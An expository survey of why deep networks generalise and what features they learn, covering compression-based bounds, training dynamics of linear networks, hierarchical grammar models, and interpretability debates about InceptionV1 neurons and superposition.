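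Wilson thinks the puzzle is overstated. He argues that decades-old theory already covers random labels, benign overfitting and double descent, and that none of them is unique to neural networks. One of his examples is a degree-150 polynomial with a larger penalty on the coefficients of higher powers of x. It can fit pure noise exactly, yet it fits structured data with a sensible curve because the penalty keeps the high-power coefficients small unless they are needed to fit the data. He calls this kind of preference a soft inductive bias because it discourages some functions without excluding any.

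The older theory gives each function h a weight P(h), chosen before seeing the data, with all the weights adding up to at most 1. If R̂(h) is the error on n training examples and R(h) the error on new ones, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every function satisfies

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √[ (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ].

The true error is at most the training error plus a penalty, which is small for functions that were given a large weight in advance. The proof starts from the fact that, for one fixed function, the probability that the true error exceeds the training error by more than s is at most e^(−2ns²). Allowing each function h a failure probability of P(h) × δ and solving for s gives the penalty. These failure probabilities add up to at most δ, and the number of functions does not appear in the bound.

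With a natural choice of P, the penalty depends on how many bits it takes to store the trained network. If C bits are enough, ln(1/P(h)) is at most C ln 2 + 2 ln C. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and δ = 0.05, the penalty is 10 percentage points when C is about 1,400 bits, or 177 bytes. Storing 1.6 million weights at 32 bits each would raise the penalty to about 1,900 points, so the bound is useful only for networks that can be compressed extremely well.

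Unlike the classical bounds, this one distinguishes true labels from random ones. Fifty thousand random labels from ten classes contain about 166,000 bits of information, and a network that reproduces them usually can't be described in fewer bits. The penalty is then more than 100 percentage points, so the bound correctly gives no guarantee.

PAC-Bayes bounds refine the idea by replacing the single function with a spread of weight settings that all work well. If many neighbouring settings are equally good, the weights need less precision and so take fewer bits to specify. This is one reason to expect flat minima, where the loss hardly rises when the weights change, to generalise better than sharp ones. Wilson also suggests that flat minima take up a larger share of weight space as networks grow, which would make them easier to find. As a ResNet-18 was made wider, the number of sharp directions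 in the loss rose up to the interpolation threshold and then fell along with the test loss.

But flatness can't be the whole explanation. In the earlier two-weight network, the weights (5, 0.2) are a much sharper fit than (1, 1) but make exactly the same predictions. Wilson accepts that it is easy to construct flatter solutions that generalise no better.

The best bound he quotes for photographs is from Sanae Lotfi and colleagues, who showed in 2022 that, with at least 95% probability, the CIFAR-10 error of a network with millions of weights was no more than 16.6%. The small Inception network had a measured error of 14.3% without regularisation, and the network in *Neural Kernels Without Tangents* had one of 4.0% when trained on heavily altered images. The bound covers a different network, so the comparison is rough, but 16.6% is about four times the error that good training achieves. For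 ImageNet, Wenda Zhou and colleagues published a bound in 2019 that was non-vacuous, which means only that it ruled out some error rates.

### What does training minimise?

A bound of this kind can certify that a compressible network generalises once training has found it, but it doesn't explain why training finds one. Wilson reports that larger networks often end up more compressible than smaller ones, and he calls the reason an open question.

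Sterkenburg and colleagues also object that the word "simple" makes these explanations sound stronger than they are. The proof above does not use simplicity. The bound would still hold if the largest weights went to long, convoluted functions, and it would be tight whenever one of those functions fit the data. The useful guarantee for photographs therefore depends on the assumption that functions with short descriptions fit them, much as the no-free-lunch argument requires a learner's bias to match its problem. Wilson's bound is valid, but it does not explain that assumption.

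Description length also depends on the choice of language, much as the norm of the weights depends on the choice of units. Suppose we record the second input of the earlier linear model in units ten times smaller, so that the example becomes (2, 10). The minimum-norm solution is now about (0.10, 0.48), which in the original units is (0.10, 4.8) instead of (2, 1). It still fits the example exactly, but its output for the input (1, 0) changes from 2 to 0.1. Gradient descent found the smallest weights both times, but the data don't determine which solution is simpler.

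One response is to stop looking for a general principle and ask which biases suit which data. Robert Batterman and James Woodward argued in 2025 that networks succeed on photographs because they can use the images' power-law spectra and correlations among more than two pixels. Sterkenburg and colleagues regard this as a retreat from the generality of the classical theory, but the narrower claim may be enough to explain image recognition.

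The explanation still lacks a measure of complexity that training can be shown to minimise and that also limits the error on new images. Description length gives a bound on that error, but nobody has shown that gradient descent minimises it. Large training steps hold down sharpness, but sharpness can change while the function, and therefore its error, stays the same. Theory comes closest to a complete account for lazy networks. Gradient descent gives them the minimum-norm solution for a fixed kernel, and theorists can estimate their test error from how well the kernel's strongest patterns line up with the labels. No comparable measure is known for networks whose features change during training.

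## How features form during training

Nobody can yet calculate which features a deep network will learn from a set of photographs. But the course of training has an exact solution for a much simpler kind of network, and this solution explains why some patterns emerge before others.

### Strong patterns first

A deep linear network, which has no nonlinear units, would be poor at recognising objects. But its output depends on the product of its layers' weights, which makes its training nonlinear. In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) solved these training dynamics for networks with two layers of weights.

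They divided the relation between inputs and correct outputs into separate patterns. Each pattern links a combination of inputs to a combination of outputs, and its strength s measures how strongly the two are correlated in the training data. Each pattern then behaves like the two-weight network discussed earlier, with s as the correct output. If the two weights are equal and their product is u, very small training steps give

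du/dt = 2u(s − u),

with time in units set by the learning rate. Growth is slow at first, because each weight changes in proportion to the other and both are small. It then speeds up and levels off as u approaches s.

Suppose one pattern has s = 4, another has s = 1, and both start at u = 0.000001. The strong pattern reaches half its final strength at time 1.9 and 99% at time 2.5, when the weak pattern has reached only about 0.01% of its own final strength. The weak pattern reaches half at time 6.9. With a single layer of weights, the equation would be du/dt = s − u, and both patterns would be half learned at time 0.7. The two-layer network therefore learns the patterns at different times because its layers multiply each other.

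Broad distinctions tend to be strong patterns because they affect many outputs at once. Suppose a network receives four unrelated inputs that stand for a dog, a cat, a car and a bus. Four of its outputs should be +1 for the animals and −1 for the vehicles, and a fifth should be +1 for the dog, −1 for the cat and 0 for the vehicles. The distinction between animals and vehicles has a strength of 4 and the one between dogs and cats about 1.4, so the network will learn the first well before the second. If its hidden layer had only one unit, it would never learn the second, because a layer with k units learns only the k strongest patterns.

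The exact solution requires inputs that are uncorrelated and have equal variance, conditions that raw pixels don't meet. It also requires starting weights that keep the patterns from interfering with each other. Simulations that started from small random weights followed nearly the same curves. A network with nonlinear tanh units, trained on the same 32 artificial items, also roughly followed them, although Saxe and colleagues warned that this agreement probably depends on the problem.

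Simon and colleagues list several factors that strengthen the preference for strong patterns, including smaller starting weights, more layers and noisier batches. They also cite a proposal that this preference helps generalisation because it lets a network learn the signal before the noise.

### Simple before complex in image networks

The best-known version of this ordering in nonlinear networks is spectral bias. Nasim Rahaman and colleagues reported in 2019 that networks fit the low-frequency part of a target function before the high-frequency part. A function of images has a high frequency if small changes to the image make its output swing back and forth. This is unrelated to the frequency of light and dark patterns within an image.

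Spectral bias alone doesn't show that features are forming. Lazy networks can have it too, because the strongest patterns of the neural tangent kernel tend to vary slowly.

*SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (2019) reports that deep networks first learn an essentially linear classifier and become more complex as training continues. The paper could not explain why training starts this way or identify which measure of complexity was increasing. The hope was to find a measure that would also imply good generalisation, but this is still missing.

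The order in which networks learn can also be described in terms of the images rather than the function being learned. According to *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (2022), networks first learn simple statistics of the images in each class, such as average pixel values and pairwise correlations, and later use more complex ones. For instance, a blue background is some evidence of an aeroplane, and a network can use it before it has any filters for wings. Since pairwise correlations can't capture edges, features that depend on edges would have to form in the later stage.

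### A formula for the first layer

The order of learning still leaves open what the features are. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, proposed a formula that they call the deep neural feature ansatz, an ansatz being an educated guess at the form of an answer. For the first layer of a trained network it is

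W₁ᵀW₁ ∝ (1/n) Σ ∇f(xᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ.

W₁ is the matrix of first-layer weights, with a row for each unit and a column for each pixel value. The sum runs over the n training images, and ∇f(x) lists how fast the network's output changes with each pixel value of image x. (The gradients in earlier sections were rates of change with the weights.)

Each side is a square matrix with one row and one column per pixel value. On the left, the diagonal entry for a pixel is the sum of its squared weights to all the units. On the right, it is the average squared effect of that pixel on the output. So if the formula holds, the first layer gives large weights to the pixels that affect the output most. The off-diagonal entries extend this to combinations of pixels. The same formula applies to deeper layers, with each layer's inputs in place of pixels.

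For example, suppose an image has three independent pixels, each +1 or −1, and the output is x₁x₂. The gradient is (x₂, x₁, 0). Averaged over all images, the outer product of the gradient with itself has ones in the first two diagonal places and zeros everywhere else. The formula therefore gives the first two pixels equal weight and the third no weight, even though neither of the first two correlates with the output on its own.

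Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested the formula on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. They trained two fully connected networks to detect glasses, one with all its layers trainable and one with its first layer frozen at its random starting weights. Both fitted the training images equally well, but the one with no frozen layer had a much lower test error, and the largest entries on the diagonal of its W₁ᵀW₁ traced the shape of a pair of glasses. On four other CelebA tasks, the correlation between the two sides of the formula ranged from 0.970 (neckties) to 0.998 (smiling). On 121 tasks with tables of data, the median correlation was above 0.85 in every layer.

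They also used the formula to find out what a network relied on. One network detected lipstick with 90.8% accuracy, but the matrix had large values around the eyes. When the researchers replaced the lips in every test photograph with those of one person, accuracy fell by 3.7 points. Replacing the eyes instead lowered it by 27.2 points, to slightly above chance.

In another experiment, a feature formed late in training. The training set contained 500 pictures of aeroplanes and 53 of trucks, and the researchers had added a small star to the corner of each picture, black for one class and white for the other. The network reached nearly 100% training accuracy while its first layer had hardly changed, and its test accuracy was about 80%. With further training, the weights on the star grew and test accuracy rose to 99.4%. The star was a shortcut, which worked because the test pictures had it too.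 Even so, the network clearly fitted its training data before it learned the feature that generalised.

### How much the formula explains

Some of the agreement between the two sides of the formula is automatic. By the chain rule, ∇f(x) = W₁ᵀg(x), where g(x) lists how fast the output changes with each first-layer sum. The right side is therefore W₁ᵀGW₁, where G is the average of g(x)g(x)ᵀ. For example, a pixel whose first-layer weights are all zero can't affect the output, however the network was trained. The substantive claim is that leaving out G makes little difference.

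The two sides of the formula can also be highly correlated when the formula is substantially wrong. In the deep linear network with patterns of strength 4 and 1, the left side, computed from the trained first layer, weights the two input directions 4 to 1, while the right side weights them 16 to 1. The formula gets the directions right but their relative weights wrong by a factor of four, yet in a large image the correlation between the two matrices could still be about 0.98. Simon and colleagues call the rule "heuristic and inexact", though often strikingly accurate about the most important directions.

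Only partial proofs of the formula exist. Radhakrishnan and colleagues derive it for networks trained one layer at a time, either on average over an ensemble or when the layer being trained starts from zero. The final version of their work appeared in *Science* in 2024. UC San Diego's *How Do Neural Networks Learn?*, an account for general readers, says that the formula also describes the language model GPT-2.

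The formula also can't predict features from the training data alone, because its right side requires the gradients of the trained network. Radhakrishnan and colleagues got around this by turning it into a training procedure, the recursive feature machine. It starts with an ordinary kernel method. It then calculates the average gradient outer product M of the resulting predictor, and measures the distance between two examples x and z as

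(x − z)ᵀM(x − z),

so that differences in influential directions count for more. It fits the kernel method again with the new distances, and repeats the cycle. No step requires backpropagation.

This lets a kernel method learn features, which the fixed kernels of lazy training cannot do. The method achieved the best results on two benchmarks covering more than 150 datasets, so this kind of reweighting is evidently useful on its own. But these datasets were tables, so the results don't show that reweighting explains the advantage of deep networks on photographs. *Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines* (2026) lists later uses, including monitoring and steering AI models, and analyses a linear version of the method in which the evolution of M is mathematically tractable.

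### A grammar with interchangeable parts

Reweighting pixels is enough to find glasses in portraits where the eyes are always in about the same place. Recognising a dog in any pose requires features that respond the same way to many different arrangements of pixels. Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues designed an artificial task, the Random Hierarchy Model, to study how such features could form (*How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, 2023).

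The model generates inputs from labels in L steps. Each class has m possible spellings, and each spelling is a sequence of s high-level features. Each of these features has m spellings in lower-level features, and so on down to the symbols of the input, which represent pixels. An input therefore has sᴸ symbols. The spellings are random, except that no two features share one. Spellings of the same feature are called synonyms because exchanging them never changes the label.

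The following small example has two classes (A and B), three levels, two-letter spellings and m = 3.

| Class or feature | Spellings |
|---|---|
| A | pq, pr, qp |
| B | qq, rp, rq |
| p | gg, gh, hk |
| q | gk, hg, kk |
| r | hh, kg, kh |
| g | xx, yz, zy |
| h | xy, yx, zz |
| k | xz, yy, zx |

To generate an input of class A, one might choose pq, then spell p as gh and q as kk, and then spell these four features as yz, xy, xz and yy. The result is yzxyxzyy. Each input takes seven choices, each among three spellings, so each class contains 3⁷ = 2,187 inputs. The 24 spellings are enough to classify all 4,374 inputs, but the learner receives only finished strings and their labels.

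A learner can use the labels to find the synonyms. Five sixths of the inputs that begin with xx belong to class A. The same is true of inputs that begin with yz or zy, because all three pairs spell g and a pair affects the label only through the letter it spells. The share is one half for the spellings of h and one sixth for those of k. A learner can therefore sort the nine pairs into three groups by how often each occurs with class A, then replace each pair with its group, which shortens the input from eight symbols to four.

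The same procedure works on the shorter strings. Those that begin with gg, gh or hk always belong to class A, so these pairs form a group corresponding to p. One more round of grouping leaves two symbols, which the learner can use to determine the class. Because a convolutional network shares weights, it needs to discover each group only once.

### How many examples it takes

The differences between groups are hard to detect because they shrink at lower levels. In the example, knowing the first high-level feature shifts the probability of class A by up to one half, but knowing the first feature one level down shifts it by at most one third. A low-level feature can occur in about m spellings at a given position, each with a randomly chosen parent. Its effect on the label is therefore an average of about m random effects, which makes it smaller by a factor of roughly √m at each level. Over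 L levels, the shift falls to about m^(−L/2).

A proportion estimated from N examples has a random error of about 1/√N. To detect a shift of m^(−L/2), N must therefore be on the order of mᴸ. Taking the number of classes into account, Cagnetta and colleagues arrive at

(number of classes) × mᴸ

examples for a deep network. Finding the synonyms at the bottom takes the most examples, because the signal gets stronger with each completed grouping.

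In the small example, the formula gives 2 × 3³ = 54 examples. For a shallow network, Cagnetta and colleagues expect the number to grow as m to the power sᴸ, which here is 3⁸ = 6,561. Only 4,374 inputs exist, so the network would have to see practically all of them. A shallow network has no intermediate layers in which to merge synonyms before combining them into larger features.

The gap between deep and shallow networks widens quickly as inputs get longer. With ten classes, inputs of 32 symbols, two-letter spellings and m = 8, there are five levels. The formula for deep networks then gives 10 × 8⁵ = 327,680 examples, while the one for shallow networks gives 8³², or about 8 × 10²⁸. For two-letter spellings and m = 8, the number of examples a deep network needs grows as the cube of the input length, so the hierarchy removes the curse of dimensionality.

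These figures come from heuristic arguments and experiments. *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks* (2023), a thesis that includes the same work, concludes that deep convolutional networks avoid the curse by building representations that stay the same when synonyms are swapped. Favero found that the number of examples diffusion models need to learn such grammars also grows only polynomially with input length.

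Hierarchy alone would not be enough for the grouping procedure to work. Suppose there are two features, 0 and 1, at every level, and that 0 is always spelled 00 or 11, while 1 is spelled 01 or 10. The label is then the parity of the input. If the input is longer than two symbols, knowing one pair does not change the probability of the label, so the grouping procedure has no correlations to use. When there are many features, random spellings almost always avoid this cancellation. By choosing spellings at random, the model therefore assumes a link between parts and labels that compositional sparsity alone does not guarantee. How strongly the small parts of photographs correlate with their labels is an empirical question.

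### Learning the grammar layer by layer

Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026) proved in *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* that a deep convolutional network can learn these grammars from about mᴸ examples, up to smaller factors. The number of training steps and the width of the network are also polynomial.

The method trains the layers one at a time, starting with the one next to the input. The first layer learns to predict the label from only the first group of s symbols. One group is not enough to classify the input well, but the best prediction for a group is the probability of each label given that group, and these probabilities are the same for all synonyms. The layer therefore produces nearly the same output for synonyms and different outputs for other groups. The next layer takes these outputs as its input and repeats the process one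 level up.

Training each layer is a convex problem, because only its final linear weights change. The nonlinear part consists of sines and cosines of fixed random sums, which turn small differences between groups into nearly perpendicular representations. This keeps errors in one layer from growing in the next. The network learns the hidden features without labels for them.

The proof makes several demands on the grammar and the network:

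- The designers know s, so the network's windows line up exactly with the groups of symbols.
- Every feature has the same number of spellings, and no spelling is ambiguous.
- Groups that aren't synonyms differ in their label probabilities by at least about m^(−l/2) at level l. Ren and colleagues show that random spellings satisfy this with high probability in one range of settings.

The "smaller factors" can also be large. In the 24-spelling example, some of them multiply the 27 examples by 486, already giving three times as many examples as there are possible inputs, so the guarantee becomes informative only for much larger grammars. Ren and colleagues prove that deep networks succeed, but the failure of shallow ones is still a conjecture.

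Photographs violate the first condition because an ear can lie across two windows, fill most of the picture in a close-up, or be hidden behind a hat. Ren and colleagues leave open whether their proof extends to hierarchies whose layout the network's designers don't know.

### Learning a hierarchy of labels

*Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models* (Daniely, 2026) drops the assumption that the designers know the hierarchy, but requires far more informative labels. Each training example comes with every label that applies to it. The simplest labels, such as "dark region", are simple functions of the input (formally, thresholds of polynomials of bounded degree). Every other label, such as "leaf", is a simple function of simpler labels. The algorithm isn't told which labels are simple or how they depend on one another.

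The network is a residual network, in which each block adds a correction to its input. The corrections start at zero, so untrained blocks pass their input on unchanged. The algorithm trains the blocks in order, each to predict all the labels. The first block learns the simplest ones. Further blocks make these predictions more confident until the next set of labels is a simple function of the network's current output, which a later block can learn. Daniely proves that the number of examples, the network size and the training time are all polynomial.

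The result covers hierarchies of any depth, whereas earlier proofs concerned functions that fairly shallow circuits could compute. It also covers functions that would probably be impossible to learn from their final label alone, such as the output of a cryptographic circuit, if the examples also include labels for the intermediate steps. Daniely takes this as a clue to why deep learning works. People can't write down how they recognise a car, but they can label its wheels and windows, and he argues that the vast number of such labels on the internet gives networks partial information about the intermediate steps.

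That argument fits a network trained on captions from the web better than it fits AlexNet, which learned from a single label per photograph. Even a photograph of a dog normally comes without the label "animal", and Daniely considers the need for complete labels a basic limitation. He says that other algorithms can learn his hierarchies from one correct label per example, but whether gradient descent on a neural network can do so is an open problem. The proof also uses an unusual loss function, which becomes infinite when a prediction has the wrong sign or is too large.

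Both proofs train one layer at a time, whereas ordinary training changes all the layers together. Layerwise training makes the mathematics manageable because each layer receives fixed inputs, but it can fail. Ren and colleagues cite a 2023 example by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li in which early layers need correcting after later layers have learned something. Daniely suspects that joint training is better in practice because later layers can start using a feature as soon as it is good enough. The proofs show that gradient descent can build a hierarchy of features under favourable conditions, but ordinary networks may build theirs differently.

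### The geometry of the last layer

Training has a much more uniform effect at the output end of the network. In 2020, Vardan Papyan and colleagues described neural collapse, in which, towards the end of training, the last hidden layer's representations of the training images in each class cluster tightly around their average. The class averages spread out evenly to form a regular simplex, which is an equilateral triangle for three classes and a regular tetrahedron for four. With ten classes, the directions from the centre to any two averages are about 96 degrees apart.

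According to Simon and colleagues, later work explains this arrangement as the one that minimises the usual classification loss with a little weight decay. They add that classes become better separated from layer to layer, often at a regular rate.

In a regular simplex, dogs are as far from cats as from lorries. This ideal arrangement depends only on the number of classes, and a network that had memorised random labels could reach it too. The features that distinguish one network from another must be in the earlier layers.

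## What trained vision networks have been found to compute

Explaining how features form requires knowing which features trained networks have. Researchers have looked for them by examining networks one unit at a time. Their standard example is InceptionV1, Google's 2014 convolutional network for sorting photographs into ImageNet's categories. These researchers call a unit a neuron, which in a convolutional layer usually means a filter together with its copies at every position.

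In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) made three claims they called speculative. The first is that neurons, or sometimes combinations of neurons in the same layer, respond to features people can understand. The second is that the weights between these features form circuits, parts of the network whose calculations people can follow. The third is that similar features and circuits appear in different networks.

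### From edges to curves

The early layers of InceptionV1 contain edge filters much like AlexNet's. In the third convolutional layer, some neurons respond most strongly to small curves at one orientation and weakly to curves that bend the opposite way. This weak response is gone by layer 3b, where a family of neurons responds to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each neuron responds most strongly to a different orientation, and together they cover the full circle.

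A curve neuron in 3b gets much of its input from simpler curve neurons in the layer below, over a grid of 5 by 5 positions. Olah and colleagues found that the strong positive weights in this grid lie along an arc. Suppose for simplicity that five positions on the arc have a weight of 1 and the other 20 have a weight of 0. A curve that follows the arc activates the simpler neurons at all five positions, for a sum of 5, while a straight edge that crosses the arc twice gives a sum of 2. If the neuron subtracts 3 before applying max(0, x), it responds to the curve and not to the edge. The real network also has negative weights for small curves that bend the wrong way, which suppresses the echo.

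The next layer combines curve neurons into detectors for circles, spirals and three-dimensional shapes. Nobody labelled curves in the training photographs, so the network developed all of these detectors by learning to name objects.

### Testing whether a neuron detects curves

A neuron that responds to many pictures of clocks might be detecting clocks, or curves, or something else that clocks have. Olah and colleagues therefore offered seven arguments that the curve neurons really detect curves. Four of them concern what makes a neuron respond:

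- Starting from noise, gradient steps on the pixels can produce an image that excites the neuron as much as possible. Such images reliably contain curves.
- The ImageNet photographs that excite the neuron most contain curves at the expected orientation.
- The neuron responds to artificial curves at that orientation, but not strongly to straight lines or sharp corners.
- When someone gradually rotates a photograph that excites one curve neuron, its response fades and the neuron for the next orientation takes over.

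The other three tests concern the weights. The incoming weights implement a procedure for detecting curves, and the output goes to neurons that would be expected to use curves, such as circle detectors. The researchers also set all the weights of a curve-detecting circuit by hand, following their own explanation, and the resulting neurons behaved much like the originals. This is the most demanding of the seven tests, because a wrong explanation would be unlikely to produce a working copy.

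The evidence is weaker for faint responses. One curve neuron responds in about 11% of cases, usually faintly. Nick Cammarata, a member of the team, sorted more than 800 images by hand without knowing how strongly each had excited it. The strongest responses came almost entirely from curves, but many weak ones came from images in which he saw none. Clear and imperfect curves account for 55% of the total when responses are weighted by strength. Some of the rest came from subtle curves he had missed, and some may be misfires. A drawn curve can excite the neuron to 24 standard deviations above its average, but a barely visible change to the drawing can shift the response by several standard deviations.

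### Assembling a dog's head

In later layers, the network detects a dog's head by combining features such as eyes, snout, fur and tongue. It does this in two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. Neurons in each pathway inhibit their counterparts in the other, which sharpens the distinction between the two directions. A later neuron adds the outputs of both pathways, so it responds to a dog's head facing either way.

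In the Random Hierarchy Model's terms, the left-facing and right-facing heads are synonyms, and the later neuron merges them. The circuit is therefore some evidence that ordinary training, in which all layers change together, can build the kind of hierarchy that theorists have studied in artificial grammars. But it is only one circuit, and Olah and colleagues mostly describe the strongest connections. Even the curve neurons have many smaller weights whose role nobody has worked out.

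### Neurons that respond to several things

Neuron 4e:55 of InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues generated images that activated it and saw whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. They concluded that the neuron responds to these separately rather than to a subtle feature that cats and cars share. They called such neurons polysemantic and considered them a major obstacle to understanding networks, because if two connected neurons have five meanings each, the single weight between them links 25 pairs of meanings.

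The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in the layer's activity. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* illustrates it with two neurons that represent five concepts. If the activities of the two neurons are treated as coordinates, the concepts can be five directions spaced 72 degrees apart. A later neuron reads out a concept by measuring how far the activity extends in that concept's direction. If only "dog" is present, at strength 1, the readout for "dog" is 1. The readouts are 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two concepts, so a threshold of 0.5 identifies "dog".

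The scheme fails when certain concepts occur together. If "dog" and a concept two places away are both present, each has a readout of only 0.19, while the absent concept between them has a readout of 0.62. Superposition is therefore useful only for features that rarely occur together, as cat faces and car fronts rarely do in the same part of a photograph. The features sharing a neuron may also have nothing in common, since many other arrangements would have worked about equally well.

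However, a network can have polysemantic neurons without using superposition. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* describes other possible causes of polysemanticity, including features that lie at right angles to one another but not along individual neurons. For example, two neurons might represent "cat" as (0.7, 0.7) and "car" as (0.7, −0.7). The first neuron then responds equally to both, even though there are as many neurons as features and a later layer can separate the two features perfectly.

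If features do lie in directions other than those of individual neurons, researchers need a way to find them. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to reconstruct a layer's activity from a few active features out of a large set, much as Olshausen and Field's method reconstructs a patch of an image. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to InceptionV1's early layers. It found additional curve detectors at orientations missing from the known family, and it split some polysemantic neurons into features that were easier to interpret. *PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) split neurons by tracing the circuit behind each of a neuron's meanings and treating each circuit as a separate "virtual" neuron, without looking for new directions.

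Both results show that more interpretable descriptions of a layer exist. But a sparse autoencoder is designed to find sparse features, so its success doesn't establish that the network itself stores features in superposition.

### Cats, cars and pointed shapes

In October 2026, Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and his former co-authors had misread the evidence. He thinks superposition is the wrong explanation for InceptionV1 and that most of its polysemantic neurons have ordinary causes, though he calls the essay a working hypothesis.

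Cammarata's main example is the neuron 4e:55. He looked again at the images that excite it and concluded that it detects V shapes, which a cat's face and the front of a car both contain. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, the neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes reduce its response. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it responds to pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Cammarata counts more than a hundred neurons in InceptionV1 that detect a pose or shape common to several kinds of object.

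The flames and pool tables are good evidence for the new reading, since they are neither cats nor cars. But a V shape doesn't obviously explain the cat legs, or why images generated to excite the neuron contain whiskers and fur. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature. If so, the neuron combines shape with more specific features, and the 2020 description of what excites it was incomplete rather than wrong. Tests like those used for curves could measure how much shape contributes by comparing the neuron's responses to plain drawn Vs, cat faces with altered outlines, and Vs made of fur.

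Cammarata also re-examined the circuit used to introduce superposition in 2020. A car feature in one layer seemed to spread across several neurons in the next layer that mainly detected dogs. He and Olah had assumed that later neurons recovered the car from that combination, as in the readout of the five concepts above. He now reports that no later neuron does so, and he knows of no other published circuit of this kind. If he is right, the most direct evidence for superposition in InceptionV1 no longer holds, although features could still share neurons in some other way.

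### How a neuron might acquire several meanings

Cammarata proposes an alternative to superposition that he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron starts with one concept and branches into neighbouring ones as training continues. His clearest example comes from a language model, where a neuron that responded to the letters "iy" went on to respond to "diy" and then to "do it yourself", a phrase that doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think its meanings were unrelated.

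CLIP is a network that OpenAI trained on images paired with text. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons in artificial neural networks* describes a neuron in CLIP that responds to a picture of a spider, an image of the word "spider", and the comic-book character Spider-Man. These images have little in common as patterns of pixels, but they all relate to spiders.

To test the proposal in image networks, Cammarata retrained the original InceptionV1 design and tracked the least understandable neurons he could find. He reports that they came to respond to neighbouring concepts rather than arbitrary ones. He attributes the confusing later layers to design flaws that made learning difficult there. After changing the architecture but keeping the network's size and training data the same, he judged 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer easily interpretable, compared with almost none in the original.

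Cammarata also trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes. Superposition predicts that a network with too few neurons will combine unrelated features. He found that small networks had broader features instead, such as a single neuron for many kinds of car, which larger networks divided among several neurons. This is better evidence against superposition than the reinterpretation of one neuron, because it tests a definite prediction of the theory. But it still depends on one researcher's judgement of which concepts are related.

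### How loosely can one define a meaning?

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK. He argues that the essay defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. He also worries that understanding part of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee a complete picture, because neurons may have quite different effects when combined.

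The first objection is hard to dismiss, because almost any set of images has something in common if the description is vague enough. A useful description has to predict which new images will excite the neuron. The V-shape description makes such predictions, but nobody can judge a figure like 99% without knowing how precise the descriptions were and how well they predicted the neurons' responses to new images.

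Results from language models show how much the definition matters. In 2023 an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. According to Hindustan Times, he now estimates that about 70% of 500 randomly sampled neurons in the same network have one main meaning. The difference must come from better tools and a different criterion. For the newer model Qwen3-32B, his figure is roughly 90%, counting a neuron's positive and negative responses separately. *I Can See Everything* rightly warns against comparing 1.7% and 90% directly.

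*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the essay's technical companion, studied another Qwen language model and came to the more moderate conclusion that most neurons have either a single role or one that matters far more than the rest, but some are "genuinely polysemantic". In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons contribute to a model's output. One neuron promotes the word "John" both in a question about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron responds to two unrelated subjects but has the same effect in both cases. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

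These studies make it more plausible that researchers have overestimated how tangled networks are, but they don't test the claims about InceptionV1. For image networks, the best-supported position is between the two theories. Many neurons have a recognisable main role, at least some of the supposedly arbitrary mixtures have a common element, and nobody has shown that superposition plays no part.

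### Do different networks learn the same things?

If features share neurons arbitrarily, a network retrained from different random initial weights should group them differently. Comparing networks can also show which features are accidents of a particular training run.

Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in every non-trivial vision network they examined carefully. They also describe neurons that detect a boundary between fine detail and smooth texture, which is useful for finding the edge of an object against a blurred background. These neurons also form a family that covers different orientations, and they have turned up in several networks. But when Yixuan Li and colleagues matched neurons across networks with the same design and different starting weights in 2015, only some neurons had close counterparts in the other networks.

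Matching single neurons can miss similarities between whole layers. Two layers might represent images in the same way except that one has its neurons in a different order, or represents each feature as a combination of several neurons. Simon Kornblith and colleagues addressed this in 2019 with a measure called centred kernel alignment, or CKA. For every pair of images i and j, let Kᵢⱼ be the inner product of their representations in one network, after subtracting the average representation, and let Lᵢⱼ be the same quantity in the other network. The linear form of CKA is

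Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²).

Centered kernel alignment gives two networks a similarity score of 1 if they have the same table of similarities between images, up to an overall scale. Reordering the neurons or rotating their activations doesn't change the score. Kornblith and colleagues showed that the score could nearly always match a layer in a small image network to the same layer in a copy trained from different random weights.

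### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that networks' representations become more alike as the networks become more capable, even if they learn from different data or for different purposes. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis, because they think the networks are converging on a common statistical model of the reality behind the data. Among 78 vision networks, those that performed well on more tasks had more similar representations. Better language models also had representations of captions that more closely resembled vision networks' representations of the corresponding pictures.

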